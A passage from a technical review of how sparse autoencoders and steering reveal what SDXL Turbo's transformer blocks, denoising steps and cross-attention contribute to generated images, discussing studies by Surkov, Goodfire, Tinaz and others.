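Shabalin and colleagues conclude that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it fits what the earlier layers have already built. If the first blocks have already formed a photograph of a person, a push towards anime at block 18 may come too late. Surkov and colleagues instead steered FLUX by adding the direction to the output of every layer from 18 onwards. They report high-quality results in schnell with 4 steps and in FLUX.1 dev with 25, although they trained their SAE only on one-step generation. Other SAEs, such as those in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders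 for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), take the denoising step into account during training. A direction added at every layer is harder for the rest of the network to override, but its success is weaker evidence that block 18 normally uses the feature that way. Neither paper tests how the choice of SAE affects steering at the scale of *D-Scope* (2026), which uses 150 SAEs.

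## What the transformer blocks of SDXL contribute to an image

All 11 transformer blocks in SDXL's U-Net receive the same encoded prompt, but users of the model already suspected that the blocks do different things. Surkov and colleagues note that users had been calling down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block.

Researchers had also found differences between layers in other text-to-image diffusion models. *P+* (Voynov et al., 2023) gave different layers different text embeddings and found that some sets of layers had more influence on objects and others on style. *An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (Agarwal et al., 2023) tested which layers and denoising steps capture attributes such as colour, object, layout and style, and found that one layer often captures several. Both groups chose the attributes or prompts themselves. An SAE finds features without such a list, so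 it can find kinds of features that nobody thought to test for.

### Removing one block at a time

Surkov and colleagues removed each block's update in turn from SDXL Turbo, and went on to study four of the blocks. Removing down.2.1 changed the entire composition, including the sizes of objects, their orientation and the framing. Removing up.0.1 took away most of the colours and textures. Without up.0.0, the picture lost local details but mostly kept its composition. Removing mid.0 had a subtle effect that they found difficult to describe.

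The network runs these blocks in the order down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0, up.0.1. Surkov and colleagues tentatively hypothesize that down.2.1 determines the overall composition, mid.0 encodes some low-level semantics, up.0.0 adds details based on both, and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style.

The ablations alone can't establish this, because part of the change in the image may come from later layers responding to activations they never normally receive. Some of the U-Net's convolutional blocks also matter about as much as the transformer blocks, according to ablation measurements that Surkov and colleagues added during NeurIPS peer review. SAEs on four transformer blocks miss whatever those convolutional blocks contribute.

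### The features behind one picture

To see what the blocks add in a particular case, Surkov and colleagues used a prompt that asked for "a cinematic shot" of a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. They took the nine features with the highest average activation in each block and changed them one at a time:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta\, S_{ij}\, f$$

Here $\Delta D_{ij}$ is the block's update at the patch in row $i$ and column $j$, $S_{ij}$ is the feature's activation there, $f$ is its decoder direction, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the change. The experiments on down.2.1 used $\beta = -6$ to turn a feature off and $\beta = 6$ to turn it up. The original update already contains the feature once, so $\beta = -1$ would cancel it. Setting $\beta = -6$ reverses the feature's contribution, leaving about −5 times the usual amount.

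Many of the features in down.2.1 correspond to phrases in the prompt:

| Feature in down.2.1 | Related to | Effect of turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| 4539 | professor sloth | removes the sloth's face, which resembles 3D animation |
| 4751 | tuxedo | changes the type of suit |
| 1226 | tuxedo | changes the shirt |
| 567 | people in the background | removes them |
| 4608 | umbrellas and tents | removes them |
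| 1674 | chains of lights | removes them |
| 3119, 2345 | party | removes some of the lights |

Strengthening the same features made these elements more prominent and sometimes altered them. The ninth feature, 2881, was active on the suit, but its top images from other prompts showed costumed characters at festive events. Feature 3119 responded to party decorations in general. A name based only on the sloth picture would have been too narrow for either feature.

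The features of up.0.1 are harder to match to phrases. Features 500, 1700 and 2727 affect light and shadow, probably because of the words "a cinematic shot". Feature 2314 affects the texture of animal hair, and three others mainly add to the glowing lights in the background. Changing one of these features leaves most of the picture as it was. Turning a feature down often has the opposite effect of turning it up. For example, feature 3936 gives blue in one direction and orange in the other. The large negative factor may explain this, because pushing past zero along a colour direction can produce another colour, while an object such as a tent has no opposite.

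In up.0.0, the features tend to represent parts of things, such as the buttons on a suit (775), collars (1550), an animal's lower jaw (153) or the top of a tent (5005). Six of the nine had the expected effect when changed. Two of the three exceptions were 2648, which responds to pavilions, and 1604, which is active on the right side of the image. Surkov and colleagues think that features in up.0.0 often need related features in the blocks before and after them, much as the anime feature in FLUX needed a prompt that already suggested a cartoon.

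It is fairly clear what most features in mid.0 respond to, but not how they affect the image. Feature 4755 is active on the bottom right of faces, 1935 on chests, 3067 on necks and anything worn around them, and 5102 along the left edge of the main object. Only 3018 was difficult to interpret. Changing these features mostly had very subtle effects. Surkov and colleagues suggest that the block encodes more abstract information, possibly including how objects in an image relate to one another.

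The blocks don't divide the picture by subject, since the same subjects come up in more than one block. People in the background activate a feature in down.2.1 and another in mid.0, and both down.2.1 and up.0.0 have features for tents and party decorations. A feature in down.2.1 can remove the tents from the scene, while one in up.0.0 affects only the upper part of a tent. But the study covers a single prompt, and ranking by average activation favours features that cover large areas.

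### Testing the roles on many features

Surkov and colleagues then averaged measurements over many features in each block. To measure texture, they generated an image from each feature with an empty prompt and calculated the image's CLIP similarity to the word "texture". For colour, they calculated the average colour of the regions where a feature is active and how far the pixels there differ from that average. A small difference means the feature tends to appear on one colour.

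They also tested whether features act locally. They took images in which a feature was strongly active, changed the feature by a factor of 10 or −10, and measured how much the pixels changed inside and outside the active area. The inside was the patches where the activation was higher than in half of the image's patches, and the outside was the patches where it was zero. The colour and pixel-change distances are sums of the differences in red, green and blue, so their maximum is 765.

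| Block | Texture score | Colour distance | Change inside / outside, factor 10 | Change inside / outside, factor −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.16 | 86.2 | 128.9 / 105.6 | 148.2 / 116.0 |
| mid.0 | 0.14 | 84.7 | 59.9 / 29.8 | 69.2 / 32.2 |
| up.0.0 | 0.18 | 86.3 | 88.6 / 37.1 | 105.3 / 38.4 |
| up.0.1 | 0.20 | 73.8 | 98.9 / 34.7 | 125.0 / 26.8 |

(The paper's caption gives the order as outside / inside, but its text describes a stronger effect inside the active area for up.0.0 and up.0.1, so the caption is presumably wrong.)

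Up.0.1 has the highest texture score and the lowest colour distance, which fits its supposed role. Random images scored 0.13 for texture and 90.7 for colour distance. But the blocks overlap considerably, since colour distances within each block vary by 15 to 21 points between features. Up.0.0 scores 0.18 for texture, the same as a collection of real texture photographs, even though its features mostly respond to parts of objects. The texture test therefore supports the label for up.0.1 but doesn't clearly distinguish it from up.0.0.

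The locality test separates the blocks better. With a factor of 10, features in up.0.1 change the active area almost three times as much as the inactive area, while for down.2.1 the ratio is only 1.2. A plausible explanation is that many layers of self-attention can still spread a change across the picture after down.2.1, and fewer can after up.0.1. Scattered activations, which leave few inactive patches far from an active one, are a less likely reason for the low ratio in down.2.1. EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the project page for the paper, describes the activations in both blocks as scattered, yet the effects are the most local in up.0.1.

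Mid.0's features are nearly as specific as those of the other blocks, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.70 between their top images compared with 0.73 to 0.76, but changing them alters the picture least. The block may use many features at once, so that changing one makes little difference, or later blocks may compensate for the change. Both explanations are consistent with these measurements.

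Surkov and colleagues also tested whether the features in down.2.1, which have usable names, cause what their names describe. The images they generated from a single feature with an empty prompt had an average CLIP similarity of 0.19 to the feature's name. This is close to the 0.21 for the images in which the feature was most active, even though GPT-4o chose the names without access to the generated images.

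### Goodfire's features for the composition block

The interpretability company Goodfire trained its own SAE on down.2.1 of SDXL Turbo and used it to build a painting app. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) describes the SAE, which has 10,240 features, twice as many as the main SAEs of Surkov and colleagues. It uses BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active features per patch, here 10, so a detailed patch can have more and a plain one fewer. Goodfire tried averages from 10 to 48 and dictionaries of 4 to 16 times the vector length, and found that an average of 10 and a dictionary of 8 times the vector length worked best.

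A picture still activates hundreds of different features, too many for someone who just wants to move a dog. Goodfire therefore groups them with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The feature activations of a picture form a matrix $X$ with 256 rows, one per patch, and 10,240 columns. NMF approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

$$X \approx WH$$

$W$ has 256 rows and $N$ columns, and $H$ has $N$ rows and 10,240 columns. Each row of $H$ defines a factor, which is a weighted group of features, and the matching column of $W$ gives the factor's strength at every patch. A user can paint a tree into the scene by changing $W$ to raise the tree factor's strength at some patches, or turn a sailboat into a ship with large sails by changing the feature weights for that factor in $H$. Using between 3 and 8 factors usually divided a picture most intuitively.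 One picture, for example, was divided into background trees, a galloping horse and a grassy field.

Some of these groups can produce things that their strongest feature can't produce alone. Goodfire found no single feature for a complete cat's head, only features such as cat eyes, close-ups of cat faces and the fur around a face. Painting with a factor that combined them produced a cat's head, but painting with only its top feature produced an odd creature. Experiments that change one feature at a time, as in the sloth study, could therefore underestimate what a block represents.

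The features Goodfire found fit the idea that down.2.1 determines what is in the scene and roughly where. Most represent physical objects, but some represent actions or interactions, such as opening one's mouth (7446), hugging (4071) or preparing to fight (9820). When a user paints the fighting feature between two animals, they turn to face each other and bare their teeth. Feature 4045 represents hands on a face in distress. When it is applied to a monkey, the monkey touches its face with its paws, and when it is applied to a Minecraft figure, the figure uses its block-shaped arms. The later layers must be adapting the general action to each body, since the added direction is the same each time.

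For people named in a prompt, down.2.1 used generic features for a human face, and later cross-attention layers added the details of the particular person. Goodfire had expected only general features like these so early in the network, but the SAE also had features for Munch's *The Scream*, the Bitcoin logo, the Oval Office and Buzz Lightyear. Goodfire suggests that such things are distinctive or frequent enough in the training data to get their own features.

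The app takes the content of a picture from the painted canvas and uses the text prompt only for style. Goodfire tried open-ended prompts, but these could conflict with the canvas in unintuitive ways. It expects that SAEs on later layers could control style without a prompt. This matches the division of work that Surkov and colleagues propose, but the examples come from a tool built to work well, and Goodfire gives no success rates. The evidence also isn't fully independent, since Goodfire chose the block knowing its reputation and the earlier SAE work.

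### Moving features from one picture to another

To measure what features do across many edits, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a "representation-based image editing benchmark". It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one visual respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same phrase with a pig. The prompts come from PIEBench, an existing benchmark for editing with diffusion inversion. To give the bunny the features of a pig, the procedure is as follows:

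1. SDXL Turbo generates both pictures in four steps from the same starting noise.
2. Grounded SAM2, a model that finds the region of an image matching a short text, marks the pig in one picture and the bunny in the other.
3. A formula ranks the features by how much more they contribute in the pig's region than in the bunny's.
4. SDXL Turbo generates the bunny picture again with the same prompt and noise, while the experimenters add some of the pig's features to the updates of the four blocks and subtract some of the bunny's.

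The pig picture is the source and the bunny picture is the target. The score of a feature $\rho$ is

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{src}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{src}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{tgt}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{tgt}}}$$

where $s_\rho^{\text{src}}$ is the feature's average activation in the source region and $s_\rho^{\text{tgt}}$ its average in the target region. Each fraction is the feature's share of the total activation. Suppose the pig's region has an average activation of 3 for a snout feature and 2 for large eyes, and the bunny's region has 3 for long ears and 2 for large eyes. The snout then scores 0.6 and the ears −0.6. Large eyes make up 40% of both totals, so they score zero and stay as they are.

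Surkov and colleagues used nine of PIEBench's ten categories, leaving out "random". They checked the first 50 examples in each and kept the 296 pairs in which both pictures contained the relevant elements and the masks covered exactly those elements. The last column of the table gives the block from which the ranking chose the most features.

| Edit | Pairs | Example | Most features from |
|---|---|---|---|
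| Change object | 36 | bunny to pig | up.0.0 |
| Add object | 27 | flowers in a woman's hair | up.0.0 |
| Delete object | 43 | a lion's laptop | up.0.0 |
| Change content | 21 | calm to laughing woman | up.0.0 |
| Change pose | 20 | dog lying down to jumping | up.0.0 |
| Change colour | 30 | black to white raven | up.0.1 |
| Change material | 26 | young man to robot | up.0.1 |
| Change background | 46 | woods to city | up.0.1 |
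| Change style | 47 | photograph to pixel art | up.0.1 |

The experimenters inserted features differently for some categories. For colour, material and background, they inserted the source features within the target's mask. Because the source and target regions have different shapes, they had to aggregate the activations, which lost the source's spatial pattern. For style, they used the whole picture and set each feature to the same value at every patch.

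LPIPS measures the distance between the edited picture and the original target, and CLIP measures the similarity between the edited picture and the source prompt, which describes the desired result. A good method reaches a high CLIP similarity at a low LPIPS. Surkov and colleagues varied the number and strength of the features to obtain a series of results for each method. A low LPIPS isn't always desirable, though, because an edit such as turning a bunny into a pig has to change the picture.

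### SAE features compared with neurons and whole updates

Surkov and colleagues compared their best SAEs, with $k = 160$, against two baselines. The first transfers neurons from the MLPs of the same blocks. They scaled the neurons' activations to make layers comparable and ranked the neurons by the absolute size of the difference, since activations can be negative. The second baseline, dense steering, adds the block's entire update from the source region and subtracts the one from the target region, so only the strength can vary.

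SAE interventions at strength 1 approach dense steering as the number of transferred features grows. With all features included, the added and subtracted directions sum to the SAE's approximation of the difference between the two updates, so any remaining gap is due to reconstruction error. A successful transfer of many features therefore mainly shows that the blocks' updates at those patches contain the desired property. Any advantage of the SAE over dense steering would have to come from transferring only part of the update.

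In one version of the paper, Surkov and colleagues report that SAE features outperformed both baselines in every category except object deletion, though they also call dense steering highly effective. A version revised after peer review no longer supports a general advantage for SAE features. In that version, SAE features and dense steering do better than neurons for content, colour, material and style. Neurons are best at changing objects when larger disturbances are allowed, and none of the methods works for pose. The revised result seems safer to rely on, especially as some categories have only about 20 pairs.

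SAE features may still be useful for understanding an edit, even where another method performs it equally well, because fewer features than neurons are needed. In the examples on EPFL's project page, transfers use 1 to 64 features from SAEs with $k = 10$, or 1,000 to 64,000 neurons. A person can inspect 64 features but would struggle to inspect thousands of neurons, and dense steering offers no components to inspect.

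When Surkov and colleagues tried to delete a laptop from a picture of a lion in a suit, it often reappeared elsewhere on the table. This is probably because the prompt for the edited picture still mentions a laptop, so cross-attention can add it again outside the masked region. Poses may be difficult to change because a jumping dog occupies different patches from one lying down, and the method doesn't move the rest of the dog's body into place.

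### Why the benchmark rarely selects down.2.1

The selected features support part of the proposed division of roles. Up.0.1 supplied the most features for colour, material, background and style, and up.0.0 supplied the most for the other five categories. Features from mid.0 seemed to have little effect. But the ranking also selected few features from down.2.1, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because adjusting that block's features by hand had changed images considerably. Their conference slides still list adding objects and changing style as the functions of down.2.1, although the benchmark's features for adding objects came mostly from up.0.0 and those for changing style mostly from up.0.1.

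Part of the disagreement over style may come from what the word "style" covers. Down.2.1 has a feature for cartoon characters (4998) and one for anime (4074), while up.0.1 has features for tiger stripes (4977) and giraffe patterns (3718). A cartoon differs from a photograph in shapes and proportions as well as surface appearance, so a block that determines composition could plausibly contribute to a cartoon style.

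Surkov and colleagues don't explain why down.2.1 is selected so rarely, but the benchmark's design may help explain it. Features are ranked by differences in activation, not by how much they change the picture. In the locality test, changing a feature by a given factor had the largest effect in down.2.1, both inside and outside the active area. A few of its features could therefore produce much of an edit's effect even if the ranking selects many more from up.0.0, in which case counting selected features would underestimate down.2.1's contribution.

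The paired prompts may also make down.2.1 less necessary. They share most of their words, and both pictures start from the same noise, so the compositions are often similar. Features equally active in both pictures cancel out in the ranking. Surkov and colleagues say that up.0.0 works well for local details in a relevant context, which they say the paired prompts provide. If the target already contains a small animal in the right place, new details may be enough to make it look like a pig. Someone who adds an object to an unrelated picture by hand has no such context and may need down.2.1 to create it. This explanation works less well for replacing a wood with a city, which presumably changes much of the scene.

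It would help to repeat the transfers with features from only one block at a time and compare each block's CLIP similarity at the same LPIPS. A strong result for down.2.1 would mean that it is ranked too low, while a weak one would suggest that these edits depend mainly on later blocks. Even then, the blocks' roles might not apply to other models. *Revelio* (2025) finds that the kind of visual information in a diffusion model's layers doesn't change steadily from coarse to fine with depth, and that it varies with the architecture and the training data.

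## How the image takes shape over the denoising steps

In a model that takes 20 to 50 denoising steps, a transformer block receives almost pure noise at the first step and a nearly finished picture at the last, so the block's features, and the effect of changing them, may differ from step to step.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older U-Net model that they ran with 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. They trained SAEs at the first, middle and last step, using the updates of three transformer blocks: the one in the bottleneck, where the grid is only 8 by 8, and the nearest ones before and after it, where the grid is 16 by 16. Each combination of block and step got its own SAEs, one for the pass with the prompt and one for the pass with an empty prompt. The SAEs have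 5,120 features and saw 200,000 prompts in training. With $k = 20$, they explained the following share of the variance in the pass with the prompt:

| Block | First step | Middle step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bottleneck | 60.5% | 45.1% | 44.8% |
| Bottleneck | 63.3% | 57.0% | 57.3% |
| After the bottleneck | 65.3% | 52.9% | 52.5% |

The activations are easiest to reconstruct at the first step, presumably because the latent contains no picture yet and they depend only on the noise and the prompt. By the middle step, the same 20 features per patch must represent more information.

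### Labelling features without a language model

Surkov and colleagues named SDXL Turbo's features with GPT-4o, using a few dozen images for each. Tinaz and colleagues object that such models make mistakes about counting and spatial relations, are sensitive to the wording of their instructions, and cost too much to run on many images. They built a pipeline from vision models instead. They generated 40,000 images, had one model list the objects in each, a second locate them and a third draw a mask around each object. They then compared each feature's active area $A$ with each object's mask $M$ by intersection over union:

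$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|A \cup M|}$$

If a feature is active on 30 patches and a lawn covers 40, with 25 in common, the union is 45 patches and the IoU is 0.56. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so "lawn" goes on the feature's list. One feature's list contains "field", "pasture", "football field" and "golf course". To summarise a list, Tinaz and colleagues average the Word2Vec embeddings of its entries, which are vectors that lie close together for words used in similar contexts.

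The masks come from the finished picture, even when the activations come from the first step. Labelling a first-step feature "lawn" therefore means that it tends to be active where a lawn will end up.

Some features don't correspond to an obvious object. A few are active almost evenly across the picture and may represent a style or setting. Others are active only in a particular corner or along an edge, whatever the picture shows. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the SAE activates these to reach the required $k$ features when there are too few meaningful ones. They might also represent position. Surkov and colleagues could predict a patch's row and column from the inputs to SDXL Turbo's four main blocks with 95.6% to 99.4% accuracy, although the model isn't explicitly given patch positions.

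### Reading the layout from the first step

To test whether the features predict where objects will appear, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from 5,000 new prompts. For each noun in a prompt, they marked every patch whose most active features had embeddings similar enough to the noun's. They compared the marked area with the object's mask in the finished image.

With bottleneck features from the first step, the average IoU was about 0.26. Two masks of equal size that share about 41% of their area would get this score, so the prediction gives a rough location rather than an outline. Nothing is recognisable in the model's decoded estimate of the final image at the same step.

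The sampler adds no fresh noise during denoising, so the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole image. The result shows that part of the layout is accessible after a fraction of one pass. Determinism alone doesn't guarantee this, since the layout could have emerged only after many steps.

The empty-prompt pass also gives a coarse layout at the first step, though a less accurate one. Since this pass doesn't receive the prompt, its information must come from the noise or from general regularities, such as grass usually being at the bottom of a picture. A baseline that ignored the noise and always predicted the usual place for each object would show how much of the 0.26 comes from such regularities.

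Accuracy levels off by the middle step. Part of the plateau comes from the reference masks, which are often less accurate than the last step's predictions. The features also keep becoming more specific. In one picture, the predicted area for "church" covers the whole building at the middle step but leaves out the doors and windows at the last step, probably because more specific features cover them instead.

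The labels show the same trend. Tinaz and colleagues measured how close the words on a feature's list are to their average, which rose from 0.588 at the first step to 0.639 and then 0.664. They define this measure as a distance but interpret higher values as tighter lists, so it is presumably a similarity. The average similarity between different features' lists fell from 0.433 to 0.344. However, early features would have more mixed labels even if they were just as specific as later ones, because objects can still shift before the picture is finished.

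### What can still be changed

Tinaz and colleagues then intervened in the bottleneck block during about the first 20 steps, the next 20 or the last 10. In one experiment, they tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. They collected all the features with the object's name on their lists, added their directions inside the chosen quarter and subtracted them everywhere else:

$$\Delta'_{ij} = \begin{cases}\Delta_{ij} + \beta\,\lVert Z_{ij}\rVert \sum_{c} f_c & \text{inside the quarter}\\[4pt] \Delta_{ij} - \sum_{c} f_c & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

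Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the block's update at a patch, $Z_{ij}$ is the vector of all feature activations there, and $f_c$ is the decoder direction of feature $c$. Scaling by the length of $Z_{ij}$ lets the same strength $\beta$ work for different objects. The second line is meant to switch the object off, but the removal is exact only where a feature's activation is 1.

The experiment covered ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, in all four quarters of the image. A segmentation model located the object in each result, and the edit counted as successful if the object's centre was in the intended quarter. Random placement would succeed 25% of the time.

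In a second experiment, they added a single feature across the whole picture to change its style. They chose features for cartoons, paintings and beach scenes, and applied each to 1,000 prompts. They counted an edit as successful if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the words on the feature's list.

| Steps changed | Object in the right quarter | Style edit successful | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
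|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(The paper's running text swaps the early and late success rates for style. These follow its table.)

Early interventions could move objects. Style features also changed the composition at this stage, but did not produce the intended style at any strength. In the middle steps, style features produced the intended style and left the objects in place, while attempts to move an object mostly distorted the picture. When Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a large book to the top-left quarter, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in that quarter turned into a second book. Late interventions of both kinds changed only small details of texture.

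The layout is easiest to predict from the features at the last step, when they closely match the finished picture. It is also hardest to change at that point, because the latent already contains the picture and changing one block's update apparently can't override it.

The contrast between the stages is probably real, but the experiments isolate it less well than a reader might infer from the numbers. The strength $\beta$ for moving objects was 4,000 in the early steps, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so the early edits were also the strongest. Tinaz and colleagues needed such a large value because the U-Net's skip connections, which carry information past the bottleneck, and the empty-prompt pass both dilute the change. They chose the style features at the middle step and used the closest matches by word embedding for the other stages, and these matches may represent the style less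 well. Any rise in similarity also counts as a success, so random changes to a picture might succeed about half the time, which makes the rates of 69% and 78% less impressive.

### Coarse and fine information in real photographs

*Revelio* examines noise levels without generating images. The researchers encoded photographs, added a set amount of noise and ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 once with an empty prompt. They then trained a small classifier to recognise what was in each photograph from the activations of one layer. Noise levels run from 0 to 1,000, with 25 corresponding to the very end of generation and 200 to somewhat earlier. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent at these two levels.

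| Layer | Pet breeds | Aircraft models | Object categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 70.0 / 68.0 | 51.8 / 50.9 | 87.6 / 88.4 |
| First upward stage | 73.3 / 65.9 | 50.5 / 49.6 | 86.5 / 87.2 |
| Second upward stage | 88.6 / 86.9 | 65.1 / 63.9 | 87.7 / 89.2 |
| Third upward stage | 81.6 / 78.5 | 50.3 / 50.5 | 81.1 / 82.7 |

The choice of layer matters much more than the noise level for fine distinctions. Moving from the bottleneck to the second upward stage adds 19 points for pet breeds, while lowering the noise level from 200 to 25 at that stage adds less than 2. For broad categories, such as ships and elephants, the bottleneck does almost as well as the best layer. The information needed to tell breeds apart peaks in the second upward stage and declines in the third, where the features respond more to textures such as grass.

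Noise has a small effect here, in the expected direction. Breeds and aircraft are mostly easier to recognise with little noise, and broad categories with a bit more. SAEs trained separately for each layer and noise level gave a similar result. *Revelio* measures a feature's purity as the standard deviation of class numbers across the ten images that activate it most. For object categories in the bottleneck, the standard deviation was 11.9 without noise, 9.4 at level 25 and 8.2 at level 200. The measure is crude, because unrelated classes can have neighbouring numbers. At level 500, features in the second upward stage responded more to low-level properties such as texture and dim light.

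Other models are more sensitive to noise. As the noise level rose from 25 to 200, accuracy on pet breeds in the best layer tested for each model fell by 5.6 points in DiT, an early diffusion transformer, and by 8.0 points in DeepFloyd-IF, which works on pixels instead of a latent.

A prompt helps more when the picture is noisier. Naming the breed in the prompt raised accuracy in the bottleneck by 15 points at noise level 25 and by 18 points at level 200. Some of this gain comes from the answer being in the prompt, since the breed name was CLIP's prediction from the clean photograph.

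These results fit the idea that broad content forms before fine detail, but they don't cover the early steps in which Tinaz and colleagues could still move objects. A classifier also can't show whether the model uses the information to draw the animal.

### Conditioning the SAE on the step

An ordinary SAE subtracts the same bias from every activation, which is a problem if the average activation depends on the noise level. Suppose one coordinate averages 4 at the first step and −2 at the last. Subtracting a bias of 1 leaves offsets of 3 and −3, and the SAE has to use features to represent them.

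Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, address this by adjusting the activation $x$ with values that depend on the step:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \cdot (1 + \text{scale}) + \text{shift}$$

A diffusion transformer already applies such a scale and shift in its adaptive normalisation layers, so TIDE takes its starting values from those layers. The dictionary stays the same at every step.

Huang and colleagues tested this on PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion transformer, with a separate SAE for each of its 28 layers. They trained on 80,000 captioned photographs with added noise, using either all the image tokens or a random sixteenth of them. These are the averages over all layers on new data:

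| Tokens used | Squared error, plain SAE | Squared error, TIDE | Cosine similarity, plain SAE | Cosine similarity, TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0123 | 0.0102 | 0.935 | 0.944 |
| One sixteenth | 0.0126 | 0.0102 | 0.962 | 0.964 |

The error falls by 17% to 19%. Huang and colleagues call the improvements slight but report that training converges much faster. Sampling the tokens improved cosine similarity more than conditioning on the step did. Because the scores are averages, they don't show at which steps the conditioning helps.

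They also don't show that the features become easier to interpret. The SAEs in this comparison have a sparsity of 5%. If that means 5% of features are active at once, TIDE's largest dictionary would use about 3,700 of its 73,728 features for a single token, too many for a person to read through. The SAEs of Tinaz and colleagues use 10 or 20.

Huang and colleagues also tracked the features during generation. The largest changes came abruptly, when contours formed. They take this as support for coarse-to-fine generation and suggest that the model may switch between two modes of sampling at that point. It isn't clear how much the timing varies between prompts.

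### One-step features in a multi-step model

Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on one-step SDXL Turbo, so none of the training activations came from a partly denoised image. The SAEs still work on four-step SDXL Turbo and the SDXL base model. With $k = 160$, their explained variance remained high at every step.

Surkov and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between feature activations at consecutive steps. It rose quickly and then stayed high for most of the process. This rules out sudden changes after the first few steps, but small changes could still add up. If consecutive steps had a similarity of 0.95, their activations would differ by an angle of 18°, and five such turns in the same direction would total 90°, enough to replace every active feature. Comparing each step with the final one would show whether this happens.

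To find out when features affect the image, Surkov and colleagues ran the SDXL base model for 25 steps and added a feature during only some of them. They tried five-step windows, such as 0 to 5 or 10 to 15, and longer windows that started at different points and continued to the end. They tested features such as cartoon style, ears, beards and tiger texture on pictures of a pirate and a cat. Adding a feature throughout changed the picture most, and later starts preserved more of the original. Features from up.0.1, the block associated with colour and texture, began to take effect later than those from down.2.1, which is associated with composition. Surkov and colleagues based this result on visual inspection of a few examples, but it agrees with what Tinaz and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

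### Is one dictionary enough for all steps?

Surkov and colleagues provide the best evidence for a single dictionary, since theirs transferred to a different model. But 160 active features can reconstruct an unfamiliar activation fairly well even if few of them represent anything specific in it, so a test with only 10 active features ($k = 10$) would be more demanding. Their steering examples partly address this concern, because the features they added in SDXL came from SAEs with $k = 10$.

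Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of three steps but didn't compare these with a shared one, so their work doesn't show that separate SAEs are necessary. Their interventions suggest that some sharing is possible, since they used the SAE from the first step throughout the early stage, about 20 steps. The cartoon feature also has the same number, 1722, in all three SAEs. Among 5,120 features, that would be an unlikely coincidence unless the SAEs started from the same random weights and the feature kept its identity during training. Comparing the feature's decoder directions in the three SAEs would show whether it is the same feature.

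TIDE is a compromise between the two approaches, and its modest gains suggest that a plain shared SAE loses only a little in PixArt-α. TIDE's scale and shift can correct for activations that grow or move as the noise decreases, but they can't add a direction that the model uses only at one stage. Comparing one shared SAE, one conditioned on the step and several separate ones, on the same model with the same $k$, would test whether such directions matter.

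A feature may need different names at different denoising steps, even if one dictionary can reconstruct the activations at all of them. Adding the cartoon feature changed the composition in the early steps, the style in the middle steps and hardly anything in the final steps. A name based on the finished pictures describes only its effect in the middle steps well. Anyone who steers with a shared dictionary would still have to test each feature at several steps.

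### Order across steps and order across blocks

*Prospect* (Zhang et al., 2023) found that a multi-step diffusion model forms the layout first, then the content, and finally the material and style. Surkov and colleagues point out that SDXL Turbo seems to follow a similar order across its blocks within a single pass.

The time-window experiments suggest that the SDXL base model already divides the work in a similar way to SDXL Turbo, with features from down.2.1 effective at earlier steps than those from up.0.1. SDXL Turbo may therefore have inherited the order of its blocks and lost only the delay between them. It is also possible that distillation created this order by moving work from the teacher's later steps into SDXL Turbo's later blocks, though the similar division in the base model makes that explanation less necessary. In either case, a texture has to fit the shape it covers, which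 would favour settling the shape first.

The parallel is looser in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where Tinaz and colleagues could read the layout from all three blocks they studied and found no strong specialisation among them. This is compatible with the division of roles in SDXL Turbo, because a block can contain information about the layout without determining it. The intervention results are harder to reconcile. In SDXL Turbo, changing features in the bottleneck block, mid.0, had only subtle effects, whereas in Stable Diffusion 1.4 Tinaz and colleagues moved objects with 80% success by changing the bottleneck. They used a very large strength over about 20 steps, so the difference may come from the experiments rather than the models. Applying equally large changes to each block at each step of four-step SDXL Turbo would separate the effect of the block from that of the step.

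## How the prompt acts on the image through attention

When SDXL draws a red fox on a stone wall, the word "red" has to affect the patches that become fur more than those that become stone. Each attention layer computes the word's effect on each patch separately at every denoising step.

### One cross-attention layer in SDXL

A cross-attention layer has several heads, which run the same calculation in parallel with different learned matrices. For one head, let $x_i$ be the activation at image position $i$ and $c_j$ the text encoders' vector for token $j$. The head computes a query for each position and a key and a value for each token:

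$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = c_j W_K, \qquad v_j = c_j W_V$$

It then turns the match between a query and the keys into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which keys have four entries, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 2. A patch on the fox's flank has a dot product of 4 with the key for "red", 6 with "fox" and 2 with "wall". Dividing by 2 gives 2, 3 and 1, and the weights come out as 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The head adds up the three value vectors in these proportions, and an output matrix $W_O$ converts the sum to the length of the residual stream. Over all heads $h$, the layer adds

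$$\Delta x_i = \sum_h \sum_j A^{(h)}_{ij}\, c_j W^{(h)}_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

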